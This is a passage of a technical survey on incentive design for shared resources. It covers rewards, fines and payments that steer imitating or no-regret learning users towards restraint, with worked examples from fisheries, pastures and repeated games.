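Someone who has to supply a city with water every day can't rely on that average. A real fish stock that falls to a few per cent of its maximum may also die out by chance, whereas in these equations it always recovers. Paarporn and colleagues call the repeated collapses extremely undesirable where people have no alternative resource. A manager who needs a steady supply would do better with the constant bonus, which gives up less than a third of the best score and causes no swings. If the manager does use a computer search, its goal should include a minimum stock or a penalty for variation.

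Influencing what users believe about the resource had a similar effect. In one version, the designer could, with little effort, persuade users that the resource was scarcer than it really was. A strong initial push kept the resource nearly full for the 50 units of time that counted towards the score. Once users realised the resource was plentiful, they defected and it collapsed. In another version, the designer could only make users' beliefs more accurate. The best policy corrected users only when they were too optimistic, which also produced large swings.

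### Rewards and fines for users who meet repeatedly

In the models so far, users react only to current payoffs. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies users who meet the same partner many times and respond to the partner's last move. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. The resource grows when p + q is above 1 and declines when it is below 1. Everyone uses the same strategy until a slightly different one does better and replaces it.

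Cooperating lowers a user's payoff by c and benefits the partner. The designer rewards a cooperator whose partner defects and fines a defector whose partner cooperates. The designer sets these amounts separately for the depleted and plentiful states. The scheme costs little once partners behave alike, but the designer has to observe both partners' choices.

Populations that start close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, can replenish the resource whatever the incentives are. But to prevent complete collapse from every starting strategy, the reward in the depleted state must exceed c, so that a user gains by being the first to spare the resource.

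Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one example, cooperating costs 1 and the fine in the depleted state is 1.6. If the reward in that state is above 1.6, the resource can settle at an intermediate level. But at a reward of 1.5, the strategies and the resource can cycle indefinitely, even though the reward exceeds the cost of cooperating.

Mandal and colleagues infer that rewards alone may be insufficient. A reward given during scarcity makes restraint worthwhile near depletion, but it doesn't reduce the profit from exploiting a cooperator once the resource has recovered. In their simulations, the resource always filled completely when the fine in the plentiful state equalled c and the incentives in the depleted state were strong enough to rule out collapse. Applying incentives in both states was also the most reliable policy for users who meet repeatedly.

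### Fitting the penalty to the mix of users

Real users consume at more than two different rates. *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers* (Kareva, Morin and Karev, 2018) models a population in which each user has its own consumption rate c and contributes to the resource in proportion to 1 − c, so users with c above 1 take more than they restore. Heavier users multiply faster, so without penalties the heaviest type takes over, and the resource collapses if that type takes enough.

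The designer adds f(c) to each user's growth rate, which is a bonus below c = 1 and a penalty above it. Kareva and colleagues compare a moderate schedule with a severe one, where a sets the scale of each:

| | Moderate schedule | Severe schedule |
|---|---|---|
| f(c) | a(1 − c)/(1 + c) | a(1 − c)³ |
| Approximate a needed to prevent collapse | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bonus at c = 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Penalty at c = 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
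| Penalty at c = 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Kareva and colleagues stress that the severe schedule works at about a tenth of the enforcement level. But the heaviest users in the table face nearly the same penalty under it as under the moderate one, and most of the saving comes from smaller bonuses and leniency towards mild overuse. According to the growth formula, users with c of about 2.3 still multiply fastest under the severe schedule, so it limits overuse but doesn't end it.

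Another advantage of the severe schedule is that its penalty keeps growing with consumption. Under the moderate schedule the penalty cannot exceed a, so a user who takes enough will always gain more than the penalty removes. Kareva and colleagues conclude that rewarding light users is also unlikely to prevent a collapse by itself. Every schedule they tested combined rewards with penalties, but their conclusion is plausible because the bonus for restraint is capped while the gain from taking more is not.

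The right penalty depends on the mix of users in the population. Kareva and colleagues simulated three starting mixes under the same penalty schedule, and those with more heavy users collapsed sooner. A penalty that protected one mix could fail with another. A mild penalty also gives heavy users time to multiply, so it may be too weak by the time it has a noticeable effect. A fishery manager would therefore need to know how the catch is divided among the boats, not just the total, and would have to revise the penalty as that division changed.

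## How can a designer guide a user who learns from experience?

The users in earlier sections either worked out their best choice or copied whoever was earning more. A user can also learn from its own results, by trying different levels of use and gradually favouring those that led to the smallest losses. A program that decides how much bandwidth to request might work this way. Dinh and colleagues study how a designer can guide such a user towards behaviour the designer has chosen. The designer first sets the payoffs, then plays the resulting game against the user for many rounds, adapting its own moves to what the user does.

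### A game against a learner

Suppose that in each round the user chooses low or high use, and the designer chooses a strict or lenient response. The table shows the user's losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, so the user wants them to be small.

| | Strict response | Lenient response |
|---|---|---|
| Low use | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| High use | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Under the lenient response, the user's payoff is 1 higher with high use than with low use, which is the same temptation as in the Prisoner's Dilemma of earlier sections. Under the strict response, which could represent an inspection with a fine, the payoff is 1 higher with low use.

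The user's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best fixed strategy would have had against the same moves by the designer. If the designer is strict in 60 of 100 rounds, a user who always chooses low use loses 96 and one who always chooses high use loses 116. A user who loses 104 therefore has a regret of 8, or 0.08 per round. A user is a no-regret learner if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The user can achieve this without knowing the table in advance.

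The game is zero-sum, so the designer gains exactly what the user loses. A minimax strategy makes a player's worst-case average result as good as possible. If the user chooses low use with probability p, it loses 1.8 − p on average under the strict response and 0.2 + p under the lenient one. Both losses equal 1 at p = 0.8. At any other p, one of the responses raises the user's average loss to 1 + |p − 0.8|. The user's only minimax strategy is therefore to choose low use 80% of the time, and the value of the game is 1. The designer's minimax strategy is to be strict half the time, so that the user loses 1 on average whether it chooses low or high use.

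### Writing the payoffs

The losses in the table come from a formula that lets the designer start with the behaviour it wants. The designer picks a target mix x for the user, a mix y for itself, a value v and a number z that sets how much is at stake. If the user has as many options as the designer has responses, Dinh and colleagues set the losses as follows:

loss from option i against response i = v − z(1 − xᵢ)/yᵢ

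loss from any other option against response i = v + zxᵢ/yᵢ

To target low use 80% of the time, the designer can set x = (0.8, 0.2), y = (0.5, 0.5), v = 1 and z = 0.5. The user's loss from low use is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.8 under the strict response and 1 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 under the lenient one. The loss from high use is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.8 under the strict response and 1 − 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.2 under the lenient one. Any z below 0.625 would give the same target with all losses positive.

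The target has to be the user's only minimax strategy, because a user with several equally safe strategies might settle on the wrong one. The published construction does not always guarantee this. Suppose the user could also choose extreme use, which the designer never wants. For unwanted options the formula subtracts z from the second expression above, so a user who chooses extreme use loses 1.3 under the strict response and 0.7 under the lenient one. A user who chooses low use 60% of the time and extreme use 40% then loses 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1 under the strict response and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1 under the lenient one, the same as on target. The target is therefore not the only minimax strategy, which contradicts the theorem. The designer can fix this by raising the losses from extreme use slightly, say to 1.4 and 0.8. On a real commons this fix would usually be necessary, since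 users can nearly always take more than the designer intends.

A designer who wants low use in every round can simply be strict in every round. The payoff from high use is then always 1 lower than the payoff from low use, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses high use must shrink toward zero. The construction is for designers who want a mixture of high and low use, which is a natural goal when the user is dividing a flow. In the earlier example of two servers, the efficient allocation sent about 17% of jobs to the slow one.

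### Why the right average is not enough

If both sides use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies approach the minimax strategies. Their strategies in any particular round need not. A common learning algorithm, multiplicative weights, gives each option a weight and multiplies it after every round by e^(−μ × loss), where μ is the learning rate. The user then chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight. (Strictly, μ has to shrink over time for regret per round to vanish, but a fixed μ keeps the arithmetic simple.)

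Suppose the designer also uses this algorithm, both sides start at 50–50 and both learn in very small steps. The equations for this game imply that the user's share of low use swings between 50% and 96% forever, averaging exactly 80%. Larger steps make the swings grow. *Last Round Convergence and No-Dynamic Regret in Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Dinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) plots a similar case, the game of matching pennies, in which two such learners spiral away from the equilibrium over 2,500 rounds. According to *Adaptive learning in continuous games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021), no-regret algorithms can reach an equilibrium, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on their tuning.

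A long period of heavy use can empty a fishery, no matter what average use would have been over the long run. The designer therefore wants last-round convergence, in which the user's current strategy approaches the target.

The designer can't steer the user to the target by playing its own minimax strategy forever. Under that strategy, the designer is strict exactly half the time, so both options give the user a loss of 1 and the user has no reason to change. A user who starts at 50% low use stays there with zero regret. Telling the user the target might work, but only if the user trusts the designer.

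The designer also fails by pushing as hard as possible, which means always being strict when the user is below the target and always lenient when the user is above it. With μ = 1, a user at 79% low use jumps to 91% after a strict round, drops back to 79% after a lenient one, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Dinh, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2020) note in *Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* that simple rules like this don't converge against a user with a constant learning rate.

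### Alternating between waiting and pushing

That paper introduced an algorithm called LRCA, for "last round convergence in asymmetric games", which alternates between the two approaches:

1. In odd rounds the designer plays its minimax strategy y*. The user stays where it is, and the designer observes its strategy.
2. In even rounds the designer finds the response that would cost the user most, and moves a share α of its own strategy from y* to that response.

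The share depends on how far the user is from the target:

α = (worst-case loss − v) / max(n/4, 2)

Here n is the number of options the user has. With two options the divisor is 2.

Take a user who starts at 50% low use. In round 1 the designer is strict with probability 0.5, both options cost 1, and the user doesn't move. Its average loss would be 1.3 under the strict response and 0.7 under the lenient one, so in round 2 the designer leans towards strictness, with α = 0.3/2 = 0.15. The probability of the strict response becomes 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.575. Low use then costs 0.97 and high use costs 1.12. With μ = 1, the odds of low use rise by a factor of e^0.15, and the user moves to 53.7%. Repeating these steps gives:

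| Round | Low use before | Strict response | Loss from low use | Loss from high use | Low use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 0.970 | 1.120 | 53.7% |
| 20 | 70.1% | 52.5% | 0.990 | 1.040 | 71.1% |
| 40 | 76.4% | 50.9% | 0.996 | 1.014 | 76.7% |
| 100 | 79.7% | 50.1% | 1.000 | 1.001 | 79.8% |

The designer pushes the user less as it approaches the target, so the user doesn't overshoot. The algorithm also corrects a user who chooses low use more often than the target. If the user chose low use 95% of the time, the designer would be strict in only 46% of even rounds and would make high use slightly more attractive. A designer who only wanted to protect the resource would have no reason to do that.

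### Which learners it works on

The 2020 proof requires the user's algorithm to be stable, meaning that the user keeps the same strategy after any round in which the designer plays y*. Multiplicative weights is stable in the example because equal losses multiply every weight by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues prove stability for a large family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader, provided that all options have the same loss against y*. These algorithms pick the strategy that minimises the sum of total past loss and a term that discourages extreme choices. Adding the same amount to every option's total loss does not change which strategy minimises that sum.

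Without stability, a no-regret learner can keep the scheme from working. Suppose a user chooses high use in odd rounds and low use in even ones. In each odd round the designer sees only high use, so it raises the strict response to 70% in the next round, when the user loses only 0.92 from low use. The user's average loss is 0.96, less than the 1 it would lose by staying on target. Constant low use would also have averaged 0.96, so the user has no regret, yet it chooses high use half the time and never gets closer to 80%.

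For stable learners, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user in the example always stays more than ε away from 80% low use. The designer's push then adds at least ε²/2 to the user's loss in every even round, so the user's average loss is at least 1 + ε²/4. But no mix of the designer's responses raises the loss from both options above 1, so always choosing one of them would have given an average loss of 1 or less. The user's regret per round would never fall below ε²/4, which is impossible for a no-regret learner. For instance, a stable user stuck at 50% low use would have an average loss of 1.0225, compared with 0.985 for constant low use.

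The same argument limits how long this can take. If the user's regret after T rounds is at most √T, the user must come within ε of the target in at most 16/ε⁴ rounds. For a distance of ten percentage points, this worst-case bound is 160,000 rounds, although the user in the table needed only 18. The bound guarantees only that the user gets this close once. Once the user is close enough, the designer can switch to y*, and a stable user will stay there. But if anything else disturbs the user's strategy, y* won't bring it back, so a careful designer would keep running LRCA.

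Dinh, Nguyen and colleagues strengthen these results. They prove that the strategy of a user who learns by multiplicative weights or follow the regularised leader converges to a minimax strategy and stays there, if the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is small enough. The losses in the example would have to be halved to meet the first condition. For multiplicative weights, they show that the user's distance from the target, measured by relative entropy, never increases from one odd round to the next. With a constant learning rate, the bound on the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 16. The proofs also cover cases in which some options have higher losses than others against y*, as extreme use does after the repair above.

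A user may notice that every odd round is the same. To hide this pattern, the designer can keep the sum of its strategies over each pair of rounds but divide it at random between the two. In the first pair of the example, the probabilities of the strict response would still add up to 1.075, but they might be 0.60 and 0.475 instead of 0.50 and 0.575. The convergence proofs still assume that the user follows its learning algorithm and is not trying to outwit the designer. Optimistic algorithms, which use the last two rounds of results to anticipate the next one, require another change. For one of these, Dinh, Tran-Thanh and colleagues have the designer play y* twice before each push, which slows the process.

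Finally, the designer may have only an estimate of y*. Dinh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a user of multiplicative weights still ends up near a minimax strategy if the estimate is good enough. In the example, it would have to be very good. If the designer took the neutral level of strictness to be 51% instead of 50%, low use would have a small advantage in every round, and the user would settle at about 88% low use, eight points higher than with the correct value.

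### How well the model fits a commons

Besides the commons, Dinh and colleagues describe a defender who uses decoys to draw attackers away from valuable computers, or false information to mislead poachers about where animals are. A zero-sum game suits these conflicts better than a commons, where users can all gain together. In the commons example, a user on target loses 1 per round, the same as with any other strategy once the designer settles at y*. Subtracting 1 from every loss would let the user break even without changing its incentives, but restraint would still leave it no better off than any other strategy.

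The theorems also cover only one learner. The designer could play a separate game with each user of a commons, but what one user gains by taking more depends on the others. Among the five users in the first section, the gain from taking 20 units instead of 12 ranged from 64 to 320, depending on how much the others took. In practice, full control of the payoffs means that the designer would have to measure this effect and cancel it in every round to keep each user's losses at the designed values.

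Both sides also see more than they would in reality. The user learns the payoff every option would have given, including those it didn't choose, and the designer observes the user's probabilities. The designer can measure x directly if it describes how a program splits its traffic, but if x is the chance that a boat overfishes on a given day, the designer sees only whether the boat overfished. Even if that chance stayed at 80% for 100 days, an estimate from those days would have a standard error of four percentage points, and the algorithm needs an exact figure every other round.

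The most serious omission is the resource itself. The fish stock from the first section has a maximum of 120 and can replace at most 30 units a year. In this example, low use is a catch of 25, high use is a catch of 40, each round lasts a year, and the user learns as in the table above. At the target of 80% low use, the average catch is 28, which a healthy stock can support. At 50%, it is 32.5, which is more than the stock can replace. If we calculate with average catches and yearly growth, a stock that starts at 84 falls to about 58 before the user has learned enough restraint for it to recover. A stock that starts at 45 is gone in the sixth year, when the user has reached only 57% low use.

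The gentle pushes that prevent overshooting are a poor choice when the stock is depleted. Being strict with certainty for one year would take the same user from 50% to 73% low use, enough to bring the average catch down to about 29. A designer with a depleted stock would do better to be strict first and aim for the exact mixture later. LRCA cannot detect such an emergency, because its push depends only on the user's distance from the target.

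### Changing payoffs that already exist

Dinh and colleagues leave open whether a designer can efficiently find a suitable set of payoffs when every change to the existing ones has a cost.

The version that followed a year later, *How to Guide a Non-Cooperative Learner to Cooperate* (Bishop, Dinh and Tran-Thanh, 2021), provides a small part of the answer. It treats the designer's own strategy as part of the goal, and presents being able to choose among payoff tables as useful when enforcing them requires costly action. Suppose inspections are expensive and the designer wants to be strict only 20% of the time. With y = (0.2, 0.8), v = 1 and z = 0.8, the formula leaves the lenient losses at 1.2 for low use and 0.2 for high use, but changes the strict ones to 0.2 and 4.2. The target is still 80% low use. The designer inspects less than half as often, but an inspection must now make high use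 worse than low use by 4 instead of 1. Bishop and colleagues don't include the cost of inspecting or of imposing a larger loss, so their method can't determine which table is cheapest.

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) does include a cost for changing payoffs. The designer starts from an existing game between several no-regret learners and incurs a cost in every round whose outcome has a changed payoff. The designer leaves the payoffs of the target outcome unchanged, so rounds on target cost nothing, and alters the others until each player's target action is better than any alternative, whatever the other players do. Each departure from the target then adds a fixed amount to a player's regret, so no-regret learners can depart only in a shrinking share of rounds. With a standard algorithm, the total cost grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so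 a game 100 times as long costs about ten times as much. This method works only if the target is a definite action, such as low use every time, and if there is room within the game's normal range of payoffs to make departures worse. For targets at the edge of that range, the designer uses incentives that change over time.

The favourable result depends on how Ma and colleagues count the cost. In *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021), a player who alters the others' payoffs pays every round for the largest change in each altered table, even if the players never reach the outcome where that change applies. A large fine is therefore expensive even if nobody incurs it, as it might be if the designer had to maintain patrols to make the threat credible. This player can alter only what the others earn from dealing with it, which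 is more realistic than full control. Mahesh and colleagues find suitable payoffs by linear programming. Their objective can be the total payoff of all players, but they mainly study how the manipulating player can earn more than its two rivals.

All of these methods assume that the designer knows the original payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) examines steering when the learner's payoffs are unknown. The steering player aims for the payoff it could secure by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond as well as it can. The paper shows that for any steering method, there is a no-regret algorithm the learner could use that prevents the steering player from reaching this level, because the steering player can't work out the learner's payoffs accurately enough. The paper also finds methods that succeed against narrower classes of learner, including one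 whose update rule and step sizes the steering player already knows. A designer can know these details about a program it has inspected, but is unlikely to know the equivalent about a fishing crew.

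## Can the payments fade once users have learned restraint?

If users only copy one another, a designer can stop paying them once they all cooperate. But a user who learns from its own results keeps trying alternatives, so it will notice if defection becomes profitable again. Whether payments can fade for such users depends on whether restraint is an equilibrium of the game without payments.

### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

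*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches no-regret learners play the same game for T rounds. The mediator can add payments to what the players earn but can't fine them. It knows the game and an upper limit on the players' regret, but not how they choose their actions. Its target is a Nash equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomises. Steering succeeds if the average payment and the gap between the players' behaviour and the target both shrink to zero as T grows.

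For a game in which everyone chooses once and at the same time, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator offers these payments:

| | Everyone else on target | Someone else off target |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses its target action | α | 1 + α |
| Player chooses anything else | 0 | 0 |

The payment of 1 covers the most a player could lose by playing the target action when others deviate, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's promised payments. The bonus α then makes the target action better than any alternative by at least α, whatever the others do.

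With a bonus of α, a player loses at least α each time they leave the target, so a player whose total regret is at most R can leave at most R/α times. A larger bonus means fewer departures, but the mediator pays it in every round that players stay on target. If regret grows with √T, the best compromise is a bonus proportional to T^(−1/4). The average payment and the gap then shrink at the same rate, and halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

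The repeated game from Hilbe and colleagues, in which any defection leads to a poorer game, can illustrate this. Suppose that two users meet many times in a season, and that each chooses one policy for the whole season. Two users who play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperate throughout. Against a user who always defects, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift alternates between cooperating and defecting. With the earlier numbers, a user's average payoffs per meeting are:

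| | Other plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1 | −0.5 |
| Always defect | 0.6 | 0 |

Restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. Users who are stuck in mutual defection need help only to get out of it. The mediator could pay α to a user who plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, plus 0.5 if the other user always defects. With regret of at most √T and a bonus of T^(−1/4), the same reasoning gives these upper limits for each user:

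| Seasons | Bonus α | Share of seasons spent defecting | Average payment | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.047 | 47,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.015 | 1.5 million |

From the first row to the last, the average payment falls to a tenth while the total grows a thousandfold. This many rounds might be practical for a program that requests bandwidth, but not for a fishing crew. But real learners may do better than the worst case. In most of the experiments by Zhang, Farina and colleagues, a common learning algorithm reached the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

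Payments alone can fail if the designer wants users to randomize, such as by each choosing at random when to draw on the resource. The LRCA algorithm could steer a user to a mixed strategy like this because the designer was itself a player in the game. A mediator who pays players but does not play may also need to send each of them private recommendations.

### Why no fixed budget is enough

The average payment can shrink toward zero, but no fixed limit on the total payment holds for every kind of no-regret learner. The proof uses two players who each choose A or B. The mediator wants both to choose B, but both choosing A is also an equilibrium, and a player will switch from A only for a payment of more than 0.5.

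Suppose the players choose A whenever that is still an equilibrium after the mediator's offers. To get them to stop choosing A, the mediator must offer more than 0.5 for some outcome, and they then choose an outcome that pays this much. A budget of 100 can cover fewer than 200 such rounds. After that, both players choose A forever. They still count as no-regret learners, because regret from a limited number of rounds adds almost nothing to the average per round in a long game.

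This means only that some no-regret learners can outlast any budget. Steering users who follow a more predictable rule can cost much less.

### When restraint is not an equilibrium

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, rewards for cooperation can't fade. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the outcomes a designer can maintain without continuing to pay are exactly the correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a private recommendation and none gains by ignoring it. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so with the standard payoffs the designer must pay each player about 1 per round to maintain cooperation, whether play lasts 10,000 rounds or 100 million.

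Zhang, Chen and colleagues allow for permanent payments if the outcome is worth the expense. In the standard game, each cooperator adds 1 to the total payoff and costs the designer 1, so a designer who cares only about total payoffs and treats payments as a pure loss breaks even at every level of cooperation. Permanent rewards make sense only if the designer also values the resource for other reasons or regards the payments as transfers rather than losses.

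In the feedback equations of Weitz and colleagues, users would start to deplete a restored resource again if the payments faded, even though the resource responds to use.

The designer might not notice at first that restraint is fading after payments stop, because learners can be slow to react. Suppose a user learns by multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, and payments make restraint better than defection by 1 per round for 1,000 rounds. If the payments then stop and defection becomes better by 1 per round, the user needs another 1,000 rounds to return to its original mix of restraint and defection. During much of that time, the scheme would appear to have produced a lasting habit.

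### Penalties that users rarely incur

A designer who can impose fines can use a cheaper method, the game redesign of Ma and colleagues, which makes departing from the target worse for whoever departs. They test it on two farmers who share a pasture. Each farmer can graze up to 15 sheep, and each sheep sells for √(30 − total number of sheep).

Without a designer, both farmers graze 12 sheep and earn 29.4 each. If both grazed 10, they would earn 31.6 each, but either one could then earn 34.4 by grazing 13. The designer makes 10 the best choice whatever the other farmer does, mainly by lowering the payoff from grazing more than 10. It also raises the payoff from grazing 10 in some cases where the other farmer grazes a different number. The farmers learn only from their own payoffs.

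| Rounds | Both graze 10 | Cost per round | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 9.4 | 94,000 |
| 100,000 | 77% | 4.2 | 420,000 |
| 1 million | 92% | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| 10 million | 98% | 0.5 | 5 million |

The cost of a round is the total amount by which the designer changes the two farmers' payoffs. It is zero when both graze 10. Dividing the average cost per round by the share of rounds in which they don't both graze 10 gives roughly 16 to 25 for each such round, with no decline in longer games. The average cost per round therefore falls only because the farmers stray less often.

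Grazing 10 sheep each instead of 12 raises the farmers' joint earnings by about 4.5 per round. The scheme's average cost per round is twice that over 10,000 rounds, and almost equal to it over 100,000, so the scheme is clearly worthwhile only in the two longest games. However, Ma and colleagues count a fine as a cost equal to a reward of the same size, so a designer who kept the fines as revenue would do better. Learning is faster when users have fewer options. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four horizons, the players chose the target in 85% to 99% of rounds, and the cost per round fell from 0.71 to 0.03 as the games got longer.

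Penalties can also stay large, unlike rewards, because a fine costs nothing while users are on target. A mediator who pays a bonus in every round on target has to keep it small, which gives users little reason to stay there. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of 2 for defecting makes cooperation better by 1. A user whose regret over T rounds is at most √T then defects in at most 1% of 10,000 rounds, or 0.01% of 100 million. With the shrinking bonus, the limits were 10% and 1%.

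The fine has to stay in force, however, because defecting would otherwise gain a user 1 again.

Ma and colleagues also describe an incentive that shrinks over time, for targets whose payoffs are already at the edge of the allowed range. The designer gradually makes every outcome's payoff equal to the target's, while keeping a small advantage for the target action. In one example based on rock-paper-scissors, this advantage shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.2), where t is the round number. It can't shrink too quickly, because its running total must grow faster than the players' regret. Over the same four horizons, the players chose the target in 34%, 60%, 76% and 88% of rounds. The designer still can't withdraw, because the original payoffs and their temptations would return.

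### Temporary rewards for users who imitate

Suppose a large population plays the season game above and follows replicator dynamics. If x is the share of users who play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, their advantage over constant defectors is 0.9x − 0.5. Restraint spreads by itself when x is above 56% and dies out when it is below.

A population that starts at 30% restrained needs only temporary help. If the designer pays restrained users 1 for each season against a defector, their advantage becomes 0.5 − 0.1x, which is always positive. Their share x then reaches 60% after about 2.75 units of time, at a total cost of 0.66 per member of the population. The designer can then stop paying, and restraint will spread to everyone. Each user ends up earning 1 per unit of time instead of 0, so the total cost per member is less than what each member gains in one unit of time.

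This calculation requires the payoffs. Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, avoid most of that requirement by letting the reward adjust itself. The reward g follows

dg/dt = φ(x)g,

where the designer chooses φ to be positive while too few users have adopted the desired behaviour and negative once enough have. The designer needs to know only some level of adoption from which the behaviour would spread unaided, and a cautious estimate will do. In coordination games, where users do best by matching the majority, Zino and colleagues prove that this brings the whole population to the desired behaviour and that the reward fades to zero.

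The payments fade exponentially near the end, so the total reward is finite. This doesn't contradict the result about fixed budgets, because that result allows for any no-regret learner, including players who return to the old equilibrium whenever the offers permit it, whereas users who follow replicator dynamics switch to whatever currently earns more.

Zino and colleagues compare two kinds of reward. An innovation reward goes to people who adopt the desired behaviour while others do not, such as a discount for the first commuters to give up driving. A conformity reward goes to people who adopt it together, such as a joint ticket for public transport. Both work in coordination games. In their example, the conformity reward worked faster but peaked at a higher level, because it has little effect while few people have adopted the behaviour. They suggest starting with the innovation reward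 and then switching to the conformity reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither reward can fade, because full cooperation is unstable without support. An innovation reward can't maintain full cooperation at any size, because cooperators collect it only when they meet a defector. A conformity reward can, but with the standard payoffs it must stay above 1. It may also end up much higher than necessary, because the adaptive rule for this case never lowers it.

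Settling for partial cooperation saves a designer money only because there are fewer cooperators to pay. To hold cooperation at 80%, the formula of Zino and colleagues gives an innovation reward of 5 for each meeting with a defector. A fifth of a cooperator's meetings are with defectors, so it receives an average of 1 per meeting, the same as before. At 99% cooperation, the reward would have to be 100 for each meeting with a defector, and the average would still be 1.

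None of these equations includes a resource. *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games* (Zino, Ye and colleagues, 2023) suggests future work on games in which users' behaviour changes their environment.

### Learning the users' payoffs

Most of these schemes require the designer to know the users' payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* showed that a player without that knowledge can't steer every no-regret learner through its own moves alone. Payments help because they let the designer find out what the users want.

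A learner responds to its whole history, so when it switches to restraint depends on past payments as well as the current one. A designer therefore can't reliably measure a user's temptation to overuse by raising the payment for restraint until the user switches. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead treat the designer and the user as opponents in a zero-sum game. Suppose high use is worth 0.4 more to a user than low use. The designer starts by paying 1 for either choice. After each round, it lowers the payment for whatever the user chose and raises the other by the same amount. Over time the payments average 0.8 for high use and 1.2 for low use, which makes the two choices equally attractive. The designer can then learn the temptation of 0.4 from the difference between the average payments.

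This works on any no-regret learner, but halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and the designer pays about 1 per round. With several users, the designer studies one at a time, paying the others to follow assigned actions, and repeats this for every combination of those actions. Five users with two actions each have 32 combinations, while five users with 16 actions each have more than a million. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that learning an arbitrary game takes a number of rounds nearly proportional to the number of combinations. A commons may be much easier to learn, because a user's payoff often depends only on their own use and the others' total use. If each of the five users can take from 0 to 15 units, the designer then has only 976 payoffs to learn for each user.

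After this learning stage, the designer can work out the best achievable outcome and steer users to it. The designer's average result, minus payments, approaches the best possible at a rate of T^(−1/4).

In a commons, this method reveals how much a user gains by changing its own action, but not how much other users' actions harm it. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer could learn that defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1, but not that it lowers the other player's payoff by 2. That loss doesn't affect what the other player chooses, so the designer can't learn it by observing choices. The designer must learn it another way, such as by measuring the resource.

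### Seeing only what users do

In a game with several steps, a designer usually sees what users did but not what they would have done in other circumstances, such as whether a crew that held back in a good year would also have done so in a bad one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on individual payments is high enough to steer players in every such game. In their counterexample, players hunt a stag together or a hare alone. The only payment that encourages the stag hunt and isn't also owed once players behave as intended applies in a rare situation, so it has to be very large. For n players, it must exceed about n/2 times the normal range of payoffs. Steering works if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

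*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) solves the harder problem in which the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only what happened. The algorithm learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium for the mediator and steers the players to it, all during play. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap to the target shrinks as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8). In ordinary one-shot games, the algorithm also learns the payoffs in fewer rounds than the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

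Both methods for learning the payoffs of several users depend on labels that the designer attaches to each round. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that users learn separately under each label, so users have no relevant history under a new label. Someone who wrote the users' software could arrange this, but people are likely to apply what they learned under one label to the next.

### Learning from responses to a charge

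*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers users who can choose any amount within a range, as in the five-user commons. The planner knows what it wants them to do but not their payoffs. It charges or pays each user an amount that changes at a constant rate with the user's choice, and it can choose what that amount is at the target. In the five-user game, the charge for taking x units could be 48(x − 12). A user who takes the target of 12 units then pays nothing and keeps all 720, whereas the earlier tax gave the same incentive but left each user with only 144 before any refund.

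The planner can find the rate of 48 by experimenting. A charge of 6 per unit lowers each user's take from 20 to 19, so lowering it to 12 requires a charge of 48. Real observations are noisy, so Vasileiou and colleagues alternate between test charges and their best current estimate of the right charge. Tests push users away from the target, but the planner needs them less and less often. The error in the planner's estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, and the average squared loss from missing the social optimum also approaches zero.

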